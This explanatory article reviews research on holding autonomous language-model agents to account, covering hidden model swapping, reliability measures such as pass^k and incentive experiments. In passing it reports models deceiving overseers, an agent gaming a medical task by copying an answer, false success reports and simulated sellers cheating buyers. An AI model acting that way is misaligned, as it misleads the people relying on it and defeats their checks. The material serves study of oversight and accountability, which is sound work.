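# Trust, incentive and accountability mechanisms for autonomous language-model agents

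## What makes a language-model agent hard to hold to account

A language-model agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that is connected to tools, memory and instructions and acts with little or no step-by-step approval from a person. It can search the web, write and run code, send messages, and place and pay for orders. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a shift in AI development towards systems that accept an instruction as loose as "go make $1 million" and then make whatever transactions their plan requires. Some of those transactions are with other agents run by strangers.

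To hold someone to account for a bad transaction, the injured party has to notice that the work was bad, find out who was behind it, and penalize that person. People have long done this to each other but have much less experience doing it to software.

### The parties, and what one hands to another

A hypothetical company that buys translations illustrates much of the difficulty. Its buying agent orders 1,000 jobs a month at $50 each from seller agents run by strangers, and nobody at the company supervises the individual orders, which total $50,000 a month. Each honest job has a 2% chance of failing the company's quality check. A dishonest seller can save $5 a job by using a cheaper model than the one it advertised. If every seller cheats, they save $5,000 a month in total. But about 20 jobs a month will fail even if every seller is honest, so the company cannot tell from one bad translation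 whether its sellers are cheating.

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. The buying agent's principal is the company. An agent's *operator* is the person or company that runs it and can change it, and others can recover money from the operator for what the agent does. Principal and operator may be the same firm, or the company may rent its buying agent from a vendor. The *developer* trained the underlying model and will probably never know about the translations. A *counterparty* is the other party to a transaction. The company's counterparties are a seller agent and the stranger behind it.

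*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the work. The buying agent receives the job of getting a document translated, the authority to spend $50 and show the document to an outsider, and the responsibility for getting a usable text back. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) starts from contract law, where a delegator assigns a duty to a delegate, who performs it for an *obligee*, the party entitled to the performance. The paper puts an agent in the delegate's place.

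A password and a budget are enough to give an agent a task and the authority to do it. Responsibility is harder to transfer, because the party owed the work can sue a human delegate but cannot, under present law, sue a piece of software. A person or firm further up the chain therefore has to be responsible. The chain can also grow long, since a seller agent may pass parts of the job to other agents, and errors compound at each step. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, calculates that three agents in a row, each right 85% of the time, deliver a correct final answer only about 61% of the time.

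How much these problems matter depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues single out *verifiability*, how easily a result can be checked, and *reversibility*, how easily it can be undone. Translations are often hard to verify because the buyer doesn't know the target language well enough to check them. Their reversibility depends on where they are used. A clumsy sentence takes a minute to fix on a web page but much longer on a printed medicine label.

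### The principal-agent problem

Economists know the underlying difficulty as the principal-agent problem. One party hands work to another whose interests differ from its own and who knows more about the work. (In economics "agent" means anyone who does the work, human or not; "hired party" avoids the clash with software agents.)

House sales are a well-measured human example. An American home seller's estate agent typically keeps 1.5% of the price, after the buyer's estate agent and both firms take their shares of a 6% commission. *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (2005), a digest article from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of a $300,000 house that would sell for 3.7% more if the owner waited another week. Of the extra $11,100, the owner would receive $10,434 and the estate agent $167. If another week of marketing costs the estate agent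 more than that, the estate agent profits by advising the owner to take the first offer, and the owner cannot easily tell this from honest advice.

Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, tested whether estate agents behave this way by comparing sales of their own houses with sales of their clients' houses. The data covered some 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, about 3,300 of them of estate agents' own homes. Those homes sold for about 3.7% more than comparable ones and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer. The price gap was 4.3% in neighbourhoods where houses differ a great deal and 2.3% where they are nearly identical and owners can learn from their neighbours' sale prices. The smaller gap where clients are better informed fits the incentive explanation better than the alternative, that estate agents simply take good advice their clients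 ignore.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies two standard terms from principal-agent theory to language-model agents. *Adverse selection* arises when one side hides information before the deal, as when the seller knows which model it runs and the buyer does not. *Moral hazard* is the temptation to cut effort or quality after the deal, when the other side cannot see it. The classic remedy for moral hazard is to pay for results. In the paper's worked example, an employer cannot observe whether a gold miner works hard. Each find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger one from one in three to two in three. On a flat wage the miner shirks and the employer can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find gives the miner enough reason to work hard, and raises the employer's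 expected profit to about $1,433 without any monitoring.

The bonus works because the employer can see how much gold the miner brought up and the miner wants the money. With a translation agent, the employer may not be able to tell how good the translation is, and the agent may not want money.

Even with human sellers, buyers of this sort of work often do not know how the seller produced it. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed and surveyed freelancers and their clients, and found that about 79% of the freelancers used AI and that they most commonly disclosed it only when a client asked. Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers assumed that clients could usually spot AI work, while clients rated their own confidence in spotting it at 3.11 on a five-point scale. Most clients were happy for freelancers to use AI in some capacity, so the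 findings do not indicate mass fraud, but they show how easily an undisclosed substitution can go unnoticed.

### What changes when the hired party is software

A buyer who hires a seller agent is hiring two parties, the model and the stranger who operates it. The operator has an ordinary motive to use a cheaper model, which saves $5 and has no penalty unless somebody notices. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyzes a hired party that chooses both the model and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, and the usual unit of billing) to spend on a job. Under a simple contract that pays in proportion to the quality of the result, the most profitable choice of model switches at a threshold, so paying slightly more may not change which model the seller uses. The calibration used six pairs of models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, so the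 threshold for translation is unknown.

Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified objective can still lead an agent to score well on the measure while missing its purpose. Rauba and colleagues are more worried, and cite experiments in which models deceived their overseers to pursue their own goals. On either view, an agent's instructions have gaps. Hadfield and Koh compare them to an incomplete contract, which cannot list every situation in advance. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove that when a contract cannot distinguish between situations that call for different actions, self-interested parties fall short of the best joint outcome whatever rewards and penalties it contains. The proof rests on a strong assumption, which fails if payments can be made large enough and tied to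 the right outcome. That is hard to do for translation, because nobody can write down in advance the right rendering of every idiom.

Some further differences have no close human parallel. One is *non-determinism*, the variation in an agent's actions or outputs between runs of the same task. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this variation persists even on the setting that should make a model always pick its most likely next word. A bad result is therefore weak evidence of bad conduct. For example, an honest seller who delivers 50 translations, each with an independent 2% chance of failing a check, has about a 64% chance of at least one failure.

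The operator can also replace the model or rewrite its instructions overnight while keeping the same name and advertisement. Mittal calls this drift, and notes that it limits the value of testing a seller in advance, since the test covers only the version that took it. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that a company selling access to a model can also answer just a fraction of requests with a cheaper substitute, and that no single response will reveal it. A translation seller who did this on one job in ten would save less than one who did it on every job, but would be harder to catch.

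There is evidence that some sellers already swap models, as in the translation example. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It tested 24 endpoints (each being one model sold by one reseller) across three resellers, and 11 endpoints (45.83%) failed a check that tries to recognise a model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and around 37% through the resellers. The check is probabilistic, so a failure suggests a swap but does not prove it, and the paper does not extend the result to the 14 other resellers it identified. Shadow APIs also breach the developers' terms merely by operating, so the result may not apply to authorised sellers.

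Agents are also hard to hold to account because they are easy to create and discard. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) estimate that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. They imagine a householder in 2030 whose agents have broken into a neighbour's network. Some of the agents involved stopped existing months before the FBI arrives. This also threatens any system that relies on an agent's past record. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that dropping one identity and creating another may be far easier for an agent than for a legally identified business.

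Lastly, an agent has nothing that anyone can take from it unless someone puts down a deposit. Hadfield and Koh point out that making agents themselves liable would require them to hold assets in their own names that a court could seize, and that even the registration systems needed for this do not exist. Arbel and colleagues propose new law to create an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run, whose property would be at risk if it caused harm. For now, the money has to come from a deposit or from the operator, who may be abroad, unable to pay or impossible to find. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, individuals with no transparent identity ran 15, and four had shut down by the time of writing.

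Even a deposit deters an agent only if losing it affects how the agent behaves. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its profile told it to create conflict, and it reasoned about each report against it as more conflict rather than as a penalty. One agent with unusual instructions can't establish how agents in general respond to penalties, but the case suggests penalizing whoever writes the profile.

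### Six grounds for trusting an agent

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compared the technical standards that agents use to find, contact and pay each other, and sorted the possible grounds for trust into six types. The examples below apply these types to the translation purchase.

| Basis | Example | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Brief: a signed credential | A translators' association certifies that the seller passed its test | The certificate may outlive the quality |
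| Claim: the seller's own description | The seller agent's profile lists "legal translation, 40 languages" | A false profile costs no more than a true one |
| Proof: technical evidence of what happened | A secure chip signs a record of which program produced the text | The right program can still translate badly |
| Stake: money at risk | The seller deposits money and loses it after proven cheating | Somebody has to prove the cheating |
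| Reputation: a summary of past conduct | Earlier buyers have rated the seller's work | Newcomers have no ratings, and false identities can supply them |
| Constraint: a technical limit on actions | The payment system blocks any order above $50 | It caps the loss without improving the work |

An *attestation* is a signed statement that a certain program ran or a certain check succeeded. It can serve as a brief, if the buyer is trusting the signer's judgement, or as a proof, if the buyer is trusting a machine's record.

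Claims are the easiest of the six to provide and the most common starting point. Mittal argues that a market that relies on claims alone will deteriorate. Current standards let an agent list a skill but not how often it performs that skill correctly, so buyers can only give every agent that lists it the same average level of trust. A careful seller who pays for a better model earns no more than one who exaggerates, and eventually stops paying for it. This is an equilibrium argument without market data to support it, though the $5 saving in the translation example is the kind of incentive it assumes.

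Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis is enough. They would require proof and stake for high-impact actions, use briefs to establish identity, and let reputation influence the ranking of sellers without ever waiving a safeguard. They analyzed these designs and did not test them, but the dependencies they identify are convincing. A stake has no effect without a way to establish misconduct, and a reputation means little if its owner can shed it. Their scheme also scales the safeguards to the harm a single action could do. The translation buyer should be careful with this scale, because a $50 order falls near the bottom of it even when a thousand such orders are exposed to the same silent change of model and could together do far more harm.

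These dependencies suggest an order for setting up such an arrangement. The buyer first measures how reliably the agent behaves, because a penalty can't be fair unless the buyer knows how often honest work fails. The next step is to find out whether the software or its operator responds to rewards and penalties. The buyer can then limit what the agent may do, arrange to identify it, record and monitor its actions, and decide how to check completed work when outputs vary. Those checks need to be in place before the buyer can build a sound reputation record or set payment, escrow (money that a third party holds until the buyer accepts the work) and stakes. Liability and insurance deal with losses larger than any deposit. Finally, the buyer tests the whole arrangement for the failures that appear when agents act for others, then decides which mechanisms the evidence supports and how to combine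 them.

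## Measuring how reliably the agent behaves

The translation example assumes that 2% of honest jobs fail the company's quality check. A real company would have to measure that rate and also find out whether the failures are random or limited to certain kinds of job. If every job has a 2% chance of failing and a second attempt usually works, the price of a usable translation includes an occasional retry, and a fair penalty has to allow for bad luck. If the seller's agent instead always fails on patents, which make up 2% of the orders, and handles everything else perfectly, the company should stop sending patents to that seller, because each retry wastes another $50.

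### Success once, at least once and every time

Evaluators tell these cases apart by running each task several times and reporting three figures. The single-run success rate is the share of all runs that succeed. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success each time it attempts any task. On average, it will pass 59% of tasks (0.9^5) five times in a row and 99.999% at least once in five tries. A second agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails the rest will score 90% on both measures. Running each task only once can't distinguish the two agents, because both would be expected to score 90%.

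Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits buyers who can recognise a good result, such as a software firm with tests for its code, because they can keep whichever attempt works. A translation company that often cannot judge the text has to use whatever the agent returns, so it should care more about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

Both figures need an estimate from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs of a task succeeded, the formulas in *Think Before You Act* (2026) are

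pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

Real agents differ in much the same way as the two imaginary ones. In the eight-run results of *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed similar shares of single runs, 29% and 28%, but their pass^8 scores were 0% and 18%. A buyer who could identify the 18% of tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed every time could safely hand them over, but Kimi K3 had no such tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs of each. Kimi K3 completed 93.89% of them at least once, but its estimated pass^20 was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs, at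 58.31%, but second on pass^20, at 46.89%. A buyer who chose by single-run success would have overlooked one of the most consistent agents.

### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Even pass^k records only whether the agent succeeded. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow a broader idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total.

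| Dimension | Measures | A failure in the translation example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; cost | The same contract comes back right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changes in data format; rewording of the request | "Translate into Brazilian Portuguese" works but "put this into Portuguese for Brazil" does not |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | The agent is equally confident about its good and bad translations |
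| Safety | Frequency of rule violations; their severity | The agent posts a confidential document to a public website |

Calibration means that work the agent rates as 80% likely to be right is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that the agent gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. The Brier score combines the two. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in everything is well calibrated but has no discrimination.

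Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Four successes out of five give 0.36. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the formula gave every task with mixed results a 0. Consistency figures from the preprint are therefore out of date.

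Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that passed an audit for errors. Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was.

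Accuracy across the 15 agents ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrower partly because consistent failure raises the score. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. The trend over time is better evidence that reliability has lagged behind accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

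The separate measures are more useful to a buyer than the total. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but several did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration had improved, but on τ-bench most models' confidence scores didn't distinguish the tasks they got right from the ones they got wrong. The translation company therefore can't rely on a seller's agent to flag its own doubtful work.

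Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. They measure safety risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

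In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that sufficiently accurate agents would in principle make measuring consistency unnecessary, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. But they think high-stakes autonomous work would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before consistency stopped mattering, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it. Their evidence comes from only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. They also used the models' least random setting where they could, which may make the agents look more reliable than they are.

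### Repeated runs of the same task

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, asked whether an agent that passes a benchmark task once would pass it again. They used Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in which scripts grade the agent's work against experts' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five runs on each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them in all five runs.

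Sonnet's single-run success rate was 19.3%, and its pass^5 was 13.8%. If it had had the same 19.3% chance on every task, pass^5 would have been about 0.03%, so its successes were concentrated on particular tasks. It passed one group of tasks reliably and an equally large group only some of the time. A buyer who tested it once on each task could not have told the two groups apart.

The team also ran five agents five times on each of 50 of the tasks. The share of tasks whose result changed between pass, partial credit and fail ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Sonnet. Five runs per task are enough to reveal instability but too few to measure it precisely. In the larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet's result had changed on only 25.3%, and at that rate a random draw of 50 would have contained about 13 unstable tasks rather than the 23 observed.

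Stability was one of four checks. The others were whether the benchmark's own grader gave the same result again, whether the agent had worked out its answer, and whether its report of success was true. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) met all four. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored full marks by copying from the instructions a value it was supposed to compute. In five repeats, it scored full marks three times and zero twice. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) met all four checks, and instability was the most common reason the others fell short. The translation company should therefore test its quality check as well as its sellers, since a check that lets bad translations through will inflate every statistic based on it.

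Variation between runs does not always matter. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, for a total of 1,140 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, runs of the same task scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order, but 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

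The agents completed 77.1% of the runs correctly. They succeeded in 90.2% of runs where they chose tools consistently and 61.2% where they did not. Differences in the inputs had no detectable link with success, because many were harmless, such as "Alice" versus "alice". Two good translations of a paragraph will also differ, so the company should look for changes in meaning or in how the agent does the work, not in wording.

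Vague requests produced the most variation. Input consistency averaged 0.52 for requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call" and 0.72 for clearly specified ones. Only four of the tasks were vague and the models are now old, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, writing clearer requests takes little effort, and a buyer can try it before paying for a better model.

### A test the buyer can run

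*Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which a Princeton group submitted to the American standards agency NIST, recommends repeating runs, rewording inputs, and recording separately how often an agent breaks a rule and how badly. The translation company could adapt these methods as follows.

1. Draw test jobs at random from past orders, so that languages, subjects and lengths appear in their usual proportions. Decide what counts as a failure before seeing any results.
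2. Run about 50 of the jobs five times each. Jobs that fail every time point to work the agent should not take, and mixed results point to chance.
3. Reword the instructions for the same jobs without changing their meaning, and see whether the results get worse.
4. Grade each failure by severity. An awkward phrase, a reversed meaning and a leaked document should not count equally.
5. Run a separate set of 300 fresh jobs once each, and use the results to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

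The last step needs fresh jobs because repeats of one job tend to succeed or fail together. Five runs on each of 60 documents make 300 runs, but only 60 independent pieces of evidence if failures depend entirely on the document. The company also shouldn't tune its instructions on the jobs it uses for the bound. The rule for approving business agents in *READY or Not* (2026) likewise fixes the system's settings on one set of cases and approves the system only if the 95% lower bound on its success rate on a separate set meets the target.

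The upper bound is simplest when nothing fails. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for ε gives the 95% upper bound,

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would complete 300 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time, so a higher rate is hard to reconcile with the result. For n clean runs the bound is approximately 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the exact formula to a rule that gives an agent more freedom after ten clean approvals, and finds that ten successes cannot exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

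An honest translation seller with a 2% failure rate would average six failures in 300 jobs and would almost never have none. The exact upper bound on the failure rate for six failures in 300 is about 3.9%. On 1,000 jobs a month, the company should expect around 20 failures but be prepared for as many as 39. A penalty that starts at the 21st failure would often punish honest sellers.

The company can calculate a separate bound for serious failures. If none of the six failures was serious, the 95% upper bound on the serious failure rate is 1%, which still allows ten serious failures a month. That might be tolerable for translations of web pages but not of medicine labels.

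Testing becomes impractical when the tolerable failure rate is very low. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a rate below 0.1%, and about 300,000 to support one below 0.001%. Rabanser and colleagues give 0.001% as the strict end of the range for high-stakes autonomous work. The translation company would need 25 years to place 300,000 orders. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of roughly three billion runs for a one-in-a-billion failure rate. When a failure would be serious enough to require such low rates, the buyer has to limit what the agent can do, because no practical test can show that it is safe enough.

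### When the bound stops holding

The calculation assumes that future jobs resemble the test jobs and that the same system will do them. A model update breaks the second assumption, and its effect is hard to predict. When Sediqin and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, the newer model was more stable on Terminal-Bench. But on the 50 repeated tasks from Agents' Last Exam, 38% changed band with the newer model, compared with 22% with the older one. The samples are small, but they give no reason to assume that an old result still holds after an upgrade. A new prompt also requires a new test, since even harmless rewording can change how an agent performs. Sellers may not announce such changes, so the company should retest on a schedule as well as after any change it knows of.

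A different mix of work can raise the failure rate without any change to the agent. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of web pages and 10% of legal documents. If legal documents make up a tenth of the orders, the overall rate is 1.9%. If their share grows to half, the rate rises to 5.5%. The company should record results by type of job so that it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes.

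Human review during the test can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. If an editor rejects bad drafts before anyone counts them, a clean record shows that the editor and the agent are reliable together. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* warns that such a record is little evidence of how the agent will perform once the editor stops reviewing its drafts.

A dishonest seller is a harder problem because it can use an excellent model for all 300 test jobs and switch to a cheap one the next day. Running 3,000 tests would not prevent this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes the general point that a stricter test cannot by itself constrain what someone does after the testing ends. The buyer has to keep observing the seller, for example by checking a sample of completed work, or restrict what the seller can change after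 the test.

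## Finding out who responds to rewards and penalties

A financial penalty might deter a seller who plans to switch to a cheaper model after the buyer's test, but it has to reach somebody who can change how the work gets done. Suppose the translation company refuses to pay $50 for a bad job. The operator loses the $50 and may go back to the better model, rewrite the agent's instructions or add a check before delivery. The developer, or an operator that trains its own version of the model, may use the rejected job in training to change how later versions behave. The agent may also handle the next job differently, but only if it has information about the lost payment and its instructions give it a reason to act on that information.

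Long experience with people and firms suggests that operators will respond to rewards and penalties. For example, estate agents held out for better prices on their own houses than on their clients'. It is much less clear that a running language-model agent responds to rewards at all, and the experiments seem at first to contradict each other.

### What makes an incentive real

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) sets three conditions for a real incentive. It must be *contractible*, meaning the principal can set it and the agent can observe it before acting. It must depend on a verified outcome, not on the agent's report of success. And it must change what the agent receives or can do. A budget the agent cannot spend fails the last condition, and so does a promotion that brings no new permissions.

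The argument for the conditions starts from an agent that picks its best action based on its options, the payoff from each and its beliefs about the world. An announcement that leaves the options and payoffs unchanged can change the agent's choice only by changing its beliefs. Telling a model "Your bonus depends on quality" might therefore change what it does, but nothing sustains the effect once the model's context resets or its experience contradicts the claim. Su calls the proof trivial, and it does not establish that wording never matters, which would require an experiment.

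The conditions are most useful when the buyer applies them to one party at a time. If the translation company writes "good work will be rewarded" into its orders, it has promised nothing definite to anyone. If it pays a $5 bonus whenever the seller's agent reports a success, it rewards the report whether or not the translation is good. If it pays the $5 only after a translation passes its own check, the operator has a real incentive. The agent still has none, because the money goes into the operator's account and the agent works with the same model, tools and budget as before.

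### Offering rewards in words

Su tested prompt wording on 60 tasks with answers that a program could check: 15 each of calendar scheduling, filtering tables, answering questions from several documents, and planning steps that depend on one another. Half the runs used a neutral prompt. In the other half, the prompt also said that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. Su also gave the agent a small model and one attempt in half the runs, and extra resources in the other half. Su ran all 60 tasks under each of the four combinations, for a total of 240 runs.

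With the small model, the agent succeeded on 90% of tasks under the neutral prompt and 86.7% under the persuasive one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). With extra resources, it succeeded on every task under both prompts. Nearly all of the improvement came from scheduling, where success under the neutral prompt rose from 60% to 100%. The other kinds of task had little or no room to improve. Sixty tasks are also too few to rule out a modest effect of wording, so the experiment is mainly evidence against a large effect.

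The upgraded setup costs 4.8 times as much as the cheap one, assuming the larger model's tokens cost four times as much as the smaller model's. At that ratio, the upgrade delivers more successes per dollar only if the cheap setup succeeds less than about 21% of the time (1 ÷ 4.8). This calculation treats a failure as producing nothing, which might suit a web page that somebody can translate again. It would be a poor guide for a medicine label, where one bad translation could cost far more than the better model.

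The jump from 60% to 100% shows that better equipment helps, but it isn't evidence that the agent responded to an incentive. The agent received a larger model, more room to reason on the valuable tasks, and a second attempt with feedback if it failed. Su assigned the larger model based on the task's value, not the agent's record, so the agent could not earn it by working well. Only the second attempt depended on a verified result, and the agent got it for failing. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the larger model from that of the retry.

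Su also reports large gains from a complete incentive system with verified bonuses, reviews and promotions, but in a simulation with no language model. The simulated agent sets its effort by a formula that includes the bonus, so it responds to bonuses by construction. Over 3,000 tasks, value per unit of cost rose from 7.09 with a fixed prompt to 16.67 with the full system, and the share of claimed successes that were false fell from 33.3% to 11.5%. In the real runs, that share was never above 1.7%. Even in the simulation, raising the bonus by half or cutting it by a third made no clear difference, while removing the rule that matched the model to the task cut the return by 79%. The simulation helps work out what would happen if agents followed the formula, but it can't establish that they do.

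A larger study of real models also found no effect from promised money. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the University of Bergamo, tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts. One prompt was neutral, two offered $0.50 per correct answer, and two said there was no payment. One prompt in each pair also told the model that it was a human participant.

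Average accuracy was 68.5% under the neutral prompt, 68.1% when the prompt ruled out payment and 68.6% when it offered money. Telling the model that it was human made no difference either. Some models did better with the offer on one task and worse on another, with no consistent pattern. Each average comes from 3,680 attempts, so an overall effect of more than about three percentage points would probably have shown up.

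Belotti and colleagues conclude that models cannot adjust their effort and in effect always try their hardest. The experiment does not quite establish this, because it gave models little opportunity to think for longer in return for money. It capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, counted longer answers as wrong, and set the reasoning effort to "high" on models with that option. Belotti and colleagues also suggest running similar tasks with and without pay, and treating a lack of response to pay as a sign that software is doing the work.

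### Payoffs inside a game

Agents look far more responsive when the payoffs are part of a game. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on four *social dilemmas*, games in which each player does better by being selfish, but everyone would do better if all cooperated. In their version of the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The researchers prompted every agent to maximise its own points.

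The researchers then added one of several mechanisms to the game. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replace worse ones.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
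| Reputation, with longer histories | New partners each round; players see a partner's past actions and those of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, simple | New partners each round; players see a partner's past actions | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | The same partners meet again with 80% probability after each round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party with a published rule choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
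| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract can make cooperating the better choice for each player, whatever the other does. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give that cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, compared with 2 for cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, compared with 1 for defecting.

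Repetition instead encourages cooperation through the points players can expect from future rounds. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, a game lasts five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 10 points each. A player who defects in the first round, against a partner who then defects for the rest of the game, can expect only 7 points: 3 from the first round and a total of 4 from the later ones.

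In mediation, the agents proposed rules for the third party and voted on them. One rule that works is for the third party to cooperate if both players have delegated to it and to defect if only one has, so that a player who does not delegate cannot exploit one who does. The agents also wrote and voted on the contracts, and one well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate.

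All these mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation, so the gaps between the scores reflect how the models handled them. In their written reasoning, the agents most often cited their own points and what the other player would do, which fits the idea that they were responding to payoffs. The reputation results fit this less well, because cooperation rose slightly when further rounds became less likely, although a shorter future should weaken the reason to protect a reputation. The agents also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Tewolde and colleagues ran each pairing only three times, so the overall averages are more reliable than the results for any one model or game.

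*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a game closer to the translation purchase. It simulates markets in which only the seller knows what the buyer needs, as with car repairs or medical treatment. Four GPT-5.1 agents sold to four others. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and fixed both. A fixed problem was worth $10 to the buyer, who could instead stay out of the market and keep $1.60. A seller could cheat by undertreating a big problem, overtreating a small one, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

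When the agents met only once and no rules applied, buyers avoided almost all sellers. The exception was sellers told to maximise the combined payoff of both sides, who set prices so low that they lost money. *Liability* brought every buyer into the market, but here it meant that the game removed the option of undertreating a big problem. The sellers who had been cheating kept overcharging. The result is evidence for restricting what an agent can do, but it is little evidence of how an agent would respond to a fine, which charges for an option without removing it.

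Erlei and Meub then let the same agents trade for 16 rounds without liability. Under *verifiability*, buyers could see which treatment they had received, and sellers could charge only for that treatment. Under *reputation*, each buyer could recognise the sellers it had dealt with before but could not see how they had treated others. The table gives the share of big problems that sellers undertreated, alongside results from a human experiment that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011.

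| Market | Humans | GPT-5.1, no stated objective | GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Reputation | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Verifiability | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

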